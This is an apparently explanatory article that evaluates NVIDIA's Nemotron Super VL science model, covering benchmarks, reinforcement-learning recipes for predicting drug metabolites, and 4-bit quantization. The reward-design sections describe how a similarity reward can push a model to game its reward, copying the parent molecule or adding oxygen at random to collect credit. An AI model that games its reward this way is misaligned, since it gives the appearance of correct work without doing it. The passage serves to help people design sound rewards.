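Keeping all questions about a molecule in either the training set or the test set prevents the same molecule from appearing in both. But drug-discovery projects often make hundreds of variants of one molecular core, so the training set could still contain a close relative of every test molecule. For a harder test, a laboratory can separate whole families of molecules, or train on older measurements and test on newer ones. The best choice depends on whether the team is improving a known drug, and so will mostly encounter close relatives, or searching for a new type of drug.

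Experimental answers aren't perfectly reliable either. Two laboratories' solubility measurements for the same compound can differ by a factor of three or more. If a question asks which of two similar compounds is more soluble, even a perfect model may disagree with the recorded answer. A laboratory's own unpublished measurements are therefore especially useful as a test, because the laboratory knows how they were made and they can't have been in the model's earlier training data.

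### Whether the accuracy is at the frontier

NVIDIA's October comparison includes no closed models and omits some of the strongest open ones, including Kimi K3, which NVIDIA used to write the solutions for Super VL's science training. Four of the six rivals are the smaller or faster versions in their families, labeled "Flash" or "Small". Among these models, Super VL is competitive but not the leader.

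Older closed models scored higher than Super VL. In November 2025, almost a year before NVIDIA released Super VL, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond and 37.5% on the full Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA's figures for Super VL are 89.5% and 29.2%. The companies may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam. Closed models have also improved since November 2025.

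NVIDIA's November technical post also suggests that stronger models exist, since its Nemotron-generated summary recommends "a stronger teacher model such as Claude Sonnet 5.5" for writing training examples. Sonnet 5.5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. The phrase "frontier level accuracy" could be fair for particular tests, but not for Super VL's science results in general.

The outside ranking in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* comes from Text Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranking expresses the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess. For two models with ratings R₁ and R₂, the first model's expected share of wins is

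1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Super VL has a preliminary style-adjusted rating of 1420, with a margin of error of 12 points, based on 2,328 votes. GLM-5.3 Flash is rated 1474, so Super VL would win about 42% of comparisons between them. Qwen3.5-122B is about level with Super VL at 1416. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a much smaller open model from Google, is rated higher at 1438, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

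Text Arena supports the general conclusion that Super VL is a capable mid-ranking model, but it isn't a science test. Voters may prefer a clear explanation of a reaction without checking whether it gives the correct product, and the text ranking doesn't cover questions about images.

### The claim about scientific coding

NVIDIA also says that Super VL has the "fastest time to solution for scientific coding". That could be true of a model that isn't the most accurate, because a fast model can make several attempts while a slower one makes its first. If an attempt takes time T and succeeds with probability p, the average time to a correct program is

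T / p,

provided that the attempts are independent and the researcher can recognise a correct program when it appears.

Inkling Small has the best score on whole SciCode problems, 18.7% compared with Super VL's 15.1%. Super VL would still take less time on average per solved problem if each of its attempts took less than 81% (15.1/18.7) as long as Inkling Small's. Super VL scores slightly better on SciCode than Qwen3.8 Flash-Next and had 1.9 times its throughput in NVIDIA's October test, so it plausibly takes less time per solved problem than that model if their answers are of similar length.

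The throughput advantage may be partly due to different number formats. The formula is too optimistic if the model keeps failing on the same problems, as its SciCode results suggest, because ten quick attempts don't help with a problem it never solves. Researchers would also need tests for the program, and in research the correct output is often unknown.

NVIDIA recorded the GPU time that several models needed for 2,193 attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, on four B200 data-centre GPUs. This is close to measuring time to solution for ordinary software work. The company reports that Super VL needed substantially less GPU time than models of similar size. But Super VL solved 51.8% of the tasks, compared with 60.4% for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next and 59.7% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The measurement supports the claim that Super VL is efficient, but it doesn't directly test scientific programming.

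### Accuracy for the model's size and cost

NVIDIA has a better case for Super VL when it compares accuracy with size. Super VL beats Nemotron 3 Ultra on all six rows of the science table, although Ultra has about 4.6 times as many total and active parameters. It also beats Qwen3.5-122B, which is nearly the same size, on every row except Humanity's Last Exam with tools. A laboratory that already runs either model could get better results on text-based science questions without buying a larger machine.

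Whether a cheaper model saves money also depends on the cost of checking its answers. If c is the cost of one answer, h the cost of checking it and p the probability that it is correct, the average cost of a correct answer is

(c + h) / p.

Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per answer and is right 75% of the time, while a large one costs 10 cents and is right 85% of the time. If a program checks the answers for free, a correct answer costs about 1.3 cents with the small model and 11.8 cents with the large one. If each check takes $10 of a chemist's time, the large model is cheaper, at $11.88 per correct answer compared with $13.35 for the small one.

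This favours Super VL for tasks such as proposing thousands of molecules that software can screen. It is less attractive for interpreting a few difficult results, where a specialist has to check every answer. Long reasoning also reduces the saving. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Super VL writes about 39,000 tokens per answer and is right 32% of the time, so each correct answer takes roughly 123,000 tokens.

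NVIDIA's strongest example is a version of the model that Lila Sciences trained further. According to 24/7 Wall St., this version reached 61% accuracy in designing recipes for quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals whose colour depends on their size. It outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a far lower running cost. A specialised model can evidently beat a much stronger general one at a narrow task. However, the 61% result is for Lila's version, not the model that other laboratories can download.

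## Training the model further for a scientific task

NVIDIA's worked example of post-training teaches Super VL to predict what the body turns a drug into, a task that doesn't involve images. According to the summary of NVIDIA's November technical post, supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy by 12% and reinforcement learning by a further 17%.

### Turning reaction records into questions

The recipe starts from a spreadsheet of experimental results, in this case the reactions in MetxBioDB. NVIDIA turns each row into a question that contains the parent compound (the molecule before the reaction) and the enzyme. The answer is the metabolite (the molecule that results). A laboratory could do the same with protein sequences or reaction conditions, as long as each row also has a measured outcome.

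The painkiller ibuprofen is a convenient example. In SMILES it is

`CC(C)CC1=CC=C(C=C1)C(C)C(=O)O`

The liver enzyme CYP2C9 attaches a hydroxyl group, an oxygen atom with a hydrogen, to the branched chain at the left end of this line. One product is 2-hydroxyibuprofen:

`CC(C)(O)CC1=CC=C(C=C1)C(C)C(=O)O`

The two lines differ only in the `(O)`. To write the second one, the model has to apply the fact that this enzyme adds oxygen, identify which carbon atom receives it, and insert three characters in the right place. The question has to include the enzyme's name because other enzymes change other parts of the molecule. UGT2B7, for instance, attaches a sugar-like group to the acid at the right end.

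CYP2C9 also makes 3-hydroxyibuprofen, which has the hydroxyl group on a neighbouring carbon atom:

`OCC(C)CC1=CC=C(C=C1)C(C)C(=O)O`

If the reference answer lists only the first product, the scoring program will treat the second as a mistake. A laboratory can avoid this by listing every known product for each pair of parent and enzyme and scoring the model's answer against the closest one. Products that nobody has looked for will still count as wrong.

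### What NeMo Gym and NeMo RL do

NeMo Gym provides the training environment: the questions and a program that scores the answers. The model writes several answers to each question, each with its own reasoning. The program extracts the final SMILES line from each answer and compares the molecule it describes with the recorded metabolite. NeMo RL then uses the scores to update the model's parameters.

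NVIDIA had already used both libraries to train Nemotron 3 Nano. Edison Scientific, which works on automating scientific discovery, uses them to run Aviary, a collection of training environments for biology, chemistry and related fields. The metabolism recipe therefore applies existing software to a new set of questions. A laboratory would spend most of its effort preparing the records and writing the scoring program.

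A molecule has many valid SMILES forms, so the program can't just compare two lines of text. Ibuprofen, for example, can also be written from the other end, as `OC(=O)C(C)C1=CC=C(CC(C)C)C=C1`. Standard chemistry software converts each line into a structure, so the program can check whether two answers describe the same molecule. It can also detect lines that don't describe a molecule, such as one with an unclosed ring.

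### How similar is similar enough?

NVIDIA measures improvement in the recipe with "molecular similarity scoring". The most common measure of this kind is the Tanimoto similarity, which compares lists of small structural features. If one molecule has a features, the other has b, and they share c, the similarity is

s = c / (a + b − c).

Two molecules with 40 and 44 features that share 36 have 48 distinct features between them, so their similarity is 36/48, or 0.75. The similarity is 1 if they share all their features and 0 if they share none.

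The result depends on what counts as a feature. A widely used method takes each atom by itself, then with its direct neighbours, then with everything up to two bonds away, and counts each distinct fragment once. By this method, ibuprofen has 26 features and each of the two hydroxylated products has 29. If the recorded metabolite is 2-hydroxyibuprofen, the possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Features | Shared with the recorded metabolite | Similarity |
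|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hydroxyibuprofen (correct) | 29 | 29 | 1.00 |
| Ibuprofen, unchanged | 26 | 21 | 0.62 |
| 3-hydroxyibuprofen | 29 | 21 | 0.57 |
| A line that isn't a valid molecule | – | – | 0 |

A model that copies ibuprofen from the question scores 0.62, higher than a model that correctly adds a hydroxyl group but puts it on the neighbouring carbon, giving 3-hydroxyibuprofen. A hydroxyl group alters all the features around it, so both molecules lack the altered features of the correct answer, but 3-hydroxyibuprofen also has altered features that the correct answer doesn't.

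A chemist would reverse this ranking and prefer 3-hydroxyibuprofen to ibuprofen, because it is a real product of the same enzyme and has the same formula as the recorded metabolite, C₁₃H₁₈O₃. Unlike the answer "ibuprofen", it would help someone searching for metabolites with a mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules, because they would look for the correct mass and then work out the position of the oxygen by other means.

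This problem is particularly severe in drug metabolism, where many reactions change only a few atoms. The parent and product are then so similar that a model can score well by copying the parent. Copying scores much lower when an enzyme cuts a large molecule in half.

Similarity scores also don't reflect the three-dimensional arrangement around an atom, because the usual feature lists leave it out. Two mirror-image molecules therefore get a perfect 1.00, even if an enzyme makes only one of them. A laboratory that cares about the difference has to use a version of the features that includes this arrangement.

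### From rewards to a change in the model

NeMo RL converts these scores into changes to the parameters. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with the others the model gave to the same question. NVIDIA's *nemotron 3.5 lightning 30b a3b*, the model card for the small text model Lightning, describes training it with GRPO in NeMo RL and NeMo Gym. The metabolism recipe uses the same two libraries, so it probably works similarly.

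If the answers in a group have rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, with average r̄ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers the ibuprofen question four times and produces each of the four answers above. The average similarity is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.36. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from two other reward rules:

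| Answer | Similarity as reward | Similarity, but 0 for copying the parent | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hydroxyibuprofen (correct) | +1.27 | +1.44 | +1.73 |
| Ibuprofen, unchanged | +0.20 | −0.93 | −0.58 |
| 3-hydroxyibuprofen | +0.06 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| Invalid line | −1.53 | −0.93 | −0.58 |

With plain similarity, training would make the correct answer more likely, but it would also slightly encourage copying. It would encourage copying more when none of the answers is correct. If the model copies ibuprofen three times and writes 3-hydroxyibuprofen once, the rewards are 0.62, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.57. They are almost equal, but dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the difference, so the only answer that contains a reaction gets an advantage of −1.73.

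An exact-match reward can't be fooled in this way, but the model learns nothing from a group with no correct answer, because all the rewards are 0. Most groups may be like this early in training. Giving no reward for an unchanged parent keeps the partial credit and removes the incentive to copy. A laboratory could also give a bonus for the correct molecular formula, which the program can calculate from the two structures. Subtracting the parent's similarity from every score would not help, since GRPO only uses differences within the group.

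Each of these rules can create a loophole. A bonus for the formula, for example, could teach a model to add an oxygen atom at random. The simplest safeguard is to have a chemist look at a few dozen high-scoring wrong answers during training, because a loophole usually produces the same odd answer repeatedly.

GRPO normally limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. For each token, it computes ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and uses the smaller of

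ρAᵢ and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ,

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token from a good answer that started with a probability of 0.30 gets no further push once it reaches 0.36. The model then has to write new answers before training can raise it again.

Every token in an answer has the same advantage, including thousands of tokens of reasoning, so if the model reaches the correct molecule by faulty reasoning, training reinforces that reasoning too. Over many questions, sound reasoning should lead to correct answers more often and so be reinforced more, but a few hundred reactions may be too few for that.

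Generating answers usually takes much of the time in this kind of training, so the features that make Nemotron quick to use also make it quicker to train. For Lightning, NVIDIA used multi-token prediction to generate answers faster, and separated generation from parameter updates so that the two could run at the same time.

### Learning first from a stronger model

NVIDIA's post describes direct reinforcement learning first, then an optional stage that can come before it. In this stage, a stronger "teacher" model, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, writes out its reasoning for some of the questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains Super VL to produce the same text. For a teacher's answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

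L = −Σ log p(yₜ | question, earlier tokens).

This is distillation, like the training on probabilities from larger Nemotron models, but here the teacher supplies only text. A laboratory can therefore use a closed model as the teacher, even if its probabilities aren't available.

One wrong token in a SMILES string usually means a different molecule, so small improvements in per-token accuracy can make the whole string much more likely to be correct. If a metabolite takes 20 tokens and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.90, it writes the whole string correctly 12% of the time. At 0.98, it does so 67% of the time.

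The teacher's examples also give reinforcement learning something to work with. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers includes at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ.

With 16 answers per group, raising the success rate p from 1% to 10% would increase the share of useful groups under an exact-match reward from 15% to 81%, more than a fivefold increase. NVIDIA describes the benefit as faster convergence. With similarity rewards, the model can learn from partly correct answers, so a warm start should matter less.

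Another chemistry project found this first stage essential. *Customized Amazon Nova models improve molecular-property prediction in drug discovery* describes training Nova 2 Lite, a general language model from Amazon, to predict molecular properties. The model needed supervised fine-tuning to predict a property from SMILES and return it in the required format. Reinforcement learning was especially important for properties with few experimental measurements. Super VL already writes SMILES well enough to score 39% on ether0, which may be why NVIDIA can treat the first stage as optional.

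A teacher's reasoning can be wrong, so a laboratory should keep only the examples that end in the recorded metabolite. If the teacher succeeds on 40% of attempts and makes four independent attempts at each question, about 87% of the questions will yield at least one usable example. In practice, the teacher will fail repeatedly on the hardest reactions, so they will be missing from the training data. Reinforcement learning is most useful for those reactions because it needs only the recorded answer.

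Using an outside teacher also weakens one of the main arguments for an open model. A drug company that chose Super VL to keep its unpublished compounds in-house would have to send them to another company's service to get the teacher's reasoning. To avoid this, the drug company could limit the first stage to public reactions from MetxBioDB and use its own compounds only in reinforcement learning, or it could run a strong open model as the teacher on its own machines.

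### How large the gains are

The figures of 12% and 17% come from a summary that a Nemotron model wrote for NVIDIA's post. NVIDIA attaches a warning that such summaries may be incomplete, and this one gives neither the starting accuracy nor the test data. It also leaves open whether the gains are percentage points or relative increases, which makes a large difference:

| Accuracy before training | After both stages, if the gains are percentage points | After both stages, if they are relative |
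|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 26% |
| 40% | 69% | 52% |
| 60% | 89% | 79% |

Starting from 40%, the model would answer more than two-thirds of the questions correctly under the first reading. Under the second, it would improve by 12 points over the two stages, which is still useful but would leave almost half its answers wrong.

"Accuracy" could mean the share of exact matches or the average similarity. If it means average similarity, the right baseline is a program that returns every parent molecule unchanged. That program would get 0.62 on the ibuprofen question without any knowledge of chemistry, so a model with an average of 0.65 could have learned very little. A laboratory that repeats the exercise should report the share of exact matches, the average similarity and the score for copying the parent.

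NVIDIA measured the gains with a limit of 16,384 output tokens per answer. An answer that reaches the limit before the model writes the final molecule presumably counts as wrong. Measured accuracy is then

(share of answers that finish) × (accuracy of the finished answers).

If half the finished answers are correct and the share that finish within the token limit rises from 80% to 98%, accuracy rises from 40% to 49% even though the model is no better at chemistry. This could realistically happen with Super VL, whose answers to graduate-level science questions average about 14,400 tokens. Finishing more answers is an improvement for anyone who has to work within a limit, but a laboratory that can allow longer answers might get part of the gain without further training.

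The size of the test set determines how much of a gain could be chance. With 200 test reactions, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies near 50% is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 5 percentage points.

A rise of 17 points would be clear evidence of improvement. A relative rise of 17%, from about 45% to 52%, would be only one and a half standard errors, though comparing the two models' answers question by question could measure the difference more precisely.

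In drug metabolism, test answers can also leak into the training data in an unusual way. Enzymes often act one after another, so the product of one reaction is the parent in the next. For example, the body turns ibuprofen into 3-hydroxyibuprofen, then oxidises that to carboxyibuprofen. If a random split puts the second reaction in the training set and the first in the test set, the test answer, 3-hydroxyibuprofen, appears as the input of a training question. To prevent this, a laboratory has to keep each chain of reactions in the same set, and preferably keep closely related drugs together as well.

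As with reaction prediction, a laboratory that only needs a list of likely metabolites should also test a specialised model. *LAGOM* (Larsson, Carlsson and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at Chalmers University of Technology and the drug company AstraZeneca. An agent based on Super VL could also call such a model as a tool, which would require no post-training for metabolism.

### Whether other skills suffer

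Training a model on one narrow task can make it worse at others, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. When NVIDIA trained Super VL, the software engineering stage badly damaged the model's ability to find information in very long texts, and NVIDIA had to add another stage to restore it.

The stage for Indian languages went better. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that only 10 billion of the stage's 100 billion tokens were Indian-language text, and the other 90 billion came from the same mixture as the stage before. Scores on five Indian-language tests rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, and NVIDIA found no losses in the English skills it tested. The large share of familiar data probably helped, although NVIDIA didn't run the same stage without it.

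A laboratory can apply the same idea by mixing metabolism questions with general ones. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning for Lightning covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, tool use and long conversations together, so the model could not easily improve in one area by getting worse in another. NVIDIA has published much of its post-training data, where a laboratory can find suitable general questions. The right proportion is hard to predict, and 90% may be more than a short training run needs.

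GRPO can also include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training then maximises

(average reward) − β × D,

where D measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones. A large β protects existing skills but slows learning, and β = 0 removes the protection.

Experience with Bolt suggests that training on SMILES alone could also weaken the model's vision, because it changes the language layers that interpret the encoder's output. A laboratory can test for this by running the same chart and document questions, along with some tasks that require tools, before and after training.

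Training on one task may also improve the model's other skills. The Nova project reports that reinforcement learning allowed the model to transfer knowledge between properties. For example, how well a molecule dissolves in fat affects how easily it crosses membranes, and both are relevant to metabolism. Training on several related properties at once is a more promising way to get this benefit than training on metabolism alone and hoping that solubility predictions improve too.

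If the general skills decline, a laboratory can keep the original model for most work and send only metabolism questions to the specialised version. This is safer than relying on one model for everything, but it requires storing and running both.

### Using the same records to train vision

Although the recipe uses only text, a laboratory could adapt it to images without new experiments. Standard chemistry software can draw each parent compound from its SMILES string. The model would then receive the drawing with the enzyme's name and write the metabolite in SMILES as before. The recorded answers and the scoring program could stay the same.

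Comparing the two versions would also measure how well the model reads drawings of molecules. Suppose the model predicts 60% of metabolites correctly from SMILES but only 48% from drawings of the same molecules. If it can't recover from a misread drawing, it must be reading about 0.48/0.60 = 80% of the drawings correctly. A laboratory would want to know this before using the model on structures in patents. Clean computer drawings are the easiest case, so the test should also include scanned pages and different drawing styles.

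### Lila Sciences and the quantum-dot result

Lila Sciences, which combines AI models with automated laboratories, post-trained Super VL and reached 61% accuracy on quantum-dot recipes. 24/7 Wall St. reported that this was better than GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. The result is the most specific evidence that post-training Super VL works in practice.

A recipe for a quantum dot specifies the starting chemicals, their proportions, the temperature and the reaction time. Small changes affect how large the crystals grow. The best proportions can differ from those in the crystal's formula. *A Large-Scale Nanocrystal Database with Aligned Synthesis–Structure–Property Data* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that proposed equal amounts of the two starting materials for magnesium fluoride, MgF₂, although the formula has twice as much fluoride as magnesium. Experiments confirmed that the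 equal ratio was critical for avoiding by-products.

That example shows why the meaning of 61% depends on how Lila scored the recipes. If Lila counted a recipe as correct only when it matched one on record, an unconventional recipe that works would count as a failure. If Lila made the quantum dots and measured them, 61% would be a laboratory success rate and much stronger evidence. The 24/7 Wall St. report doesn't give the scoring method, the number of recipes or Astra's score. With 100 recipes, the standard error of a 61% score would be about 5 percentage points, so a narrow lead over Astra could be due to chance.

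If each recipe leads to an experiment, accuracy matters more than the model's low running cost. If experiments cost $200 each and attempts are independent, a success rate of 61% instead of 50% saves about $72 per working recipe, probably far more than the model's answers cost.

Lila also has resources that most laboratories lack. Lila Sciences' *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit* (June 2026) says that the company trains reasoning models, including Nemotron 3, on data from its own automated laboratories. NVIDIA's *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy* adds that Lila trains with NeMo RL and NeMo Gym and has used Nemotron 3 Nano and Super. When Super VL came out in October, Lila already had experience with its direct predecessor and the same software. A group starting from a spreadsheet probably won't get a comparable result within a month.

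The automated laboratories could also improve the reward. Lila Sciences' *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* describes using real experiments to check a model's ideas and provide the signal for reinforcement learning. An experiment can show that a recipe works even if no database records it, but it takes much longer than a similarity calculation. A single pass over a thousand questions with 16 answers each would require 16,000 experiments, so researchers with an automated laboratory would probably still use recorded results for most of the training and test only the most informative answers.

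NVIDIA has a financial interest in Lila as well as in the model. Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025) reported in October 2025 that NVIDIA's venture arm had joined a $115 million funding round. The 61% could be accurate, but a repeat of the test by an outside group would be much stronger evidence than another announcement from either company.

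The quantum-dot result also isn't evidence that the model's vision helps. 24/7 Wall St.'s description doesn't mention images, and a recipe's chemicals, amounts, temperatures and times are easy to give as text. Lila has instruments that produce images, including scanning electron microscopes, and a model that used pictures of the finished crystals could suggest how to correct a failed recipe. To show that vision helped, Lila would have to compare results with and without the pictures.

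### What the other partners are doing

For the other partners, the launch material describes uses and work in progress, which are weaker evidence than a test score:

| Organisation | Work with Super VL | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lila Sciences | Trained the model to design quantum-dot recipes | Reported score of 61% |
| Terray Therapeutics | Using and customising the model for life science | Description of use |
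| Therna | Using and customising the model for life science | Description of use |
| Argonne National Laboratory, US | Integrating the model into agents for drug and scientific discovery | Work in progress |
| Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | Integrating the model into agents for drug and scientific discovery | Work in progress |
| RIKEN, Japan | Building agents on the model | Work in progress |

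NVIDIA lists the uses at Lila, Terray and Therna together, without assigning them to particular companies or specifying whether they involve images.

The three research centres could provide more useful evidence later, because an agent has to combine the model with search, simulation and other tools. But a good agent wouldn't necessarily prove that the model is good. If an agent finds a promising drug after a chemistry program has ranked ten thousand candidates, the result may be due mostly to the program. The centres could test this by replacing Super VL with another open model and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged.

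Some partners also use other NVIDIA models, whose successes are easy to mistake for Nemotron's. NVIDIA has named Terray among companies that released models developed with BioNeMo, its platform for biology and drug discovery. On 1 December, two weeks after the launch of Nemotron for Science, NVIDIA presented Therna as a partner for CodonFM 5B, a separate biology model that it is promoting for designing new treatments. If Therna designed a treatment with CodonFM, that would not be evidence of how well Super VL works.

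## Hardware, numerical precision and price

The 4-bit version of Super VL takes up 75 gigabytes instead of 249, so a laboratory can run it on one large GPU, or even on a DGX Spark. It scores almost the same as the original on most tests, including those with images. Training the model further takes many more GPUs. Renting the model from a hosting company can cost less than a cent per paper.

### Memory for the model and its inputs

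In BF16, each parameter takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so 120 billion parameters need about 240 gigabytes. In NVFP4, each parameter takes 4 bits and every group of 16 shares an 8-bit scale, which comes to 4.5 bits per parameter:

120 billion × 4.5 / 8 = 67.5 gigabytes.

The actual files are larger. The downloadable model's 124.5 billion parameters take up 249 gigabytes in BF16. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives 74.987 gigabytes for the 4-bit version, an average of 4.82 bits per parameter, because NVIDIA keeps the more sensitive parts in 8-bit (FP8) or 16-bit formats. The published dimensions give roughly this breakdown:

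| Part of the 4-bit version | Format | Parameters (billions) | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, including those in the drafting head | NVFP4 | 117.4 | 66.0 |
| Mamba-2 and attention layers | FP8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Vocabulary table at output | FP8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vision encoder, projector, input table and other parts | BF16 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Total | | 124.5 | 75.0 |

The vision encoder and projector stay at 16 bits, so the model turns an image into the same vectors in both versions. Any loss on images comes from the language layers that process those vectors.

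File sizes can mislead because some catalogues list them in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than ordinary ones. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16* (2026) lists the predecessor at 230.27 GB in BF16. At two bytes per parameter, 230.27 ordinary gigabytes would hold only 115 billion parameters, fewer than the predecessor has, so the listing must use binary gigabytes. The predecessor's 4-bit file, listed at 74.85 GB, would then take up about 80 ordinary gigabytes.

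Long inputs add little to the memory required. The 8-bit attention cache takes 4.1 gigabytes per million tokens, so four simultaneous conversations of that length add about 16 gigabytes, bringing the total to about 92 gigabytes plus working memory for the software. NVIDIA also tested a 4-bit cache, which would need 2.3 gigabytes per million tokens and gave similar accuracy. The released version uses 8 bits because the software handles that format better.

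The 4-bit version of Super VL barely fits on one H100, a common data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The BF16 version needs at least four H100s. For the predecessor, Nemotron 3 Super, the cloud company Lambda lists a minimum of one B200, a newer GPU with more than twice the H100's memory, at 4 bits, and two H100s or B200s at 8 bits. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B BF16*, a guide to running the predecessor with the widely used serving program vLLM, uses eight H200s by default, which leaves plenty of room for simultaneous users.

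GPUs older than the B200's Blackwell generation can store the 4-bit weights but do the arithmetic with 16-bit inputs. They save the same amount of weight memory but don't get the speedup from 4-bit arithmetic.

### How NVFP4 rounds a weight

A 4-bit number in NVFP4 can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, or their negatives. To store a group of 16 weights, the software chooses a scale s, divides each weight by it, and rounds to the nearest available value q. The GPU later recovers an approximate weight by multiplying:

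w ≈ s × q.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.12. With s = 0.02, that weight becomes exactly 6. A weight of 0.047 becomes 2.35, which rounds to 2, so the model will use 0.04 instead. (The scale is itself an 8-bit number, so the software has to round it too.)

Fitting the scale to the largest weight doesn't always give the smallest error. If the other 15 weights in the group are all 0.10, dividing them by a scale of 0.02 gives 5, halfway between 4 and 6, so rounding leaves each weight off by 0.02. With a scale of 0.025, all 15 become exactly 4, and only the largest weight is off by 0.02. The sum of squared errors falls by a factor of 15.

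NVIDIA tries many scales for each group of weights and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. Across 12 scores, this method reached 100.06% of the BF16 model's performance, compared with 98.58% when the scale was set to fit the largest weight.

On Blackwell GPUs, the experts also round the vectors they receive to 4 bits. NVIDIA set the scales for these vectors by running 1,024 examples with both images and text through the model. Text alone would have been a poor basis for the scales, because image tokens can have a different range of values from text tokens.

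### How distillation repairs some of the damage

After rounding, NVIDIA trains the 4-bit model to match the original's probabilities for each next token, a method called quantization-aware distillation. A standard measure of the difference is

D = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p is the original model's probability for token v and q is the 4-bit model's. If the original gives the SMILES pieces `C`, `O` and `N` probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the 4-bit model gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, D is about 0.10. It is zero when the probabilities agree.

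Training of this kind normally keeps a more precise copy of each weight and rounds it whenever the model runs. Small corrections accumulate in the precise copy until they change the rounded value. In the example above, the weight of 0.047 is rounded to 0.04 until training pushes the precise copy past 0.05, and then it is rounded to 0.06. A later correction to one weight can compensate for the rounding of another.

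NVIDIA trained only the rounded parts of the language model and froze the vision encoder and projector. The released version had 200 rounds of this training, and more rounds didn't reliably help. At the rate NVIDIA reports, 200 rounds take about 2,000 GPU-hours.

A laboratory that trains the BF16 model on its own data has to round the result again to get a 4-bit version, but it could skip the distillation. Rounding alone took NVIDIA about 27 GPU-hours and preserved a median of 98.98% of the BF16 scores in tests of the final model with a 4-bit cache. Distillation raised the median to 100.12%.

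### What the 4-bit version loses

NVIDIA ran both versions of Super VL on the same tests with the same settings. The table shows the change in percentage points from BF16 to 4 bits, next to the corresponding change for Lightning:

| Test | Input | Super VL | Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Text | +0.38 | −1.07 |
| SciCode, single steps | Text | −0.52 | −1.21 |
| SciCode, whole problems | Text | −0.96 | – |
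| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Text | +2.11 | −2.39 |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge in ten languages) | Text | −3.15 | – |
| CharXiv | Charts | −0.93 | – |
| MMLongBench-Doc | Page images | 0.00 | – |
| MathVision | Diagrams | −0.37 | – |
| V* | Photographs | +0.35 | – |
| Video-MME-v2 | Video | −0.31 | – |
| ScreenSpot Pro (finding items on a screen) | Screenshots | −1.28 | – |

Rounding shouldn't make a model better at command-line tasks, so the gain on Terminal-Bench roughly shows how much scores vary by chance. The change on GPQA Diamond is less than one question out of 198.

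The 4-bit version loses about a quarter of a percentage point on average across NVIDIA's 11 multimodal tests. Its loss on CharXiv is larger, at about one more wrong answer per hundred charts. Losses this small make it reasonable to use the 4-bit version for charts and document pages. None of the tests covers faint bands on gels, which it might miss more easily than thick lines on a chart.

NVIDIA reports that the 4-bit version keeps a median of 99.62% of the BF16 score across 36 benchmarks, but larger losses on individual benchmarks don't show up in a median. On MRCR-128k, which tests finding one of several nearly identical passages, a 4-bit model with 8-bit attention layers, like the released version, lost 3.63 points. That loss is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A chemist who asks about one of eight similar syntheses in a long document therefore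 has more reason to prefer BF16 than one who asks about a single chart.

### What a DGX Spark can do

NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron 3 model family (Nemotron-3-Nano or Nemotron-3-Super) on DGX Spark* describes the DGX Spark as having one GPU and 128 gigabytes of memory, which the GPU shares with the main processor. The 4-bit version of Super VL fits and leaves about 53 gigabytes for the cache, the software and the operating system. The BF16 version would need almost twice the machine's total memory.

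NVIDIA recommends running the predecessor with an 8-bit cache, so that a context of one million tokens fits, and with at most four simultaneous requests. Super VL's cache and file size are similar, so the same settings should be a good starting point.

The main disadvantage is speed. For each token, the GPU has to read about 10 gigabytes of weights: the active experts at 4 bits, and the Mamba-2 layers, attention layers and other parts at higher precision. The Spark's memory supplies at most 273 gigabytes a second, which limits a single user to about

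273 / 9.8 ≈ 28 tokens a second

without drafting. Drafting can exceed this limit, although each drafted token also needs its own experts from memory.

Users' measurements for Nemotron 3 Super fit this estimate. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Any one had already deployed this one?*, one user reports 18.5 tokens a second with another 4-bit format, and 17.6 with the context window set to a million tokens. In *Try this*, another forum user, deanc, advertises a setup that reaches 20 to 22. Nemotron 3 Super is a text model, so these speeds don't include the time Super VL needs to encode images. NVIDIA reports that storing the main layers of the separate LiLiCorr drafter in 4 bits makes Super VL 11% faster on a Spark, and that storing its output layer in 4 bits adds another 5%.

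At 20 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 seconds, or more than 13 minutes if the model first generates 15,000 tokens of reasoning. These times are acceptable for a few difficult questions about confidential data. Processing a thousand papers one after another, with one long answer for each, would take about nine days.

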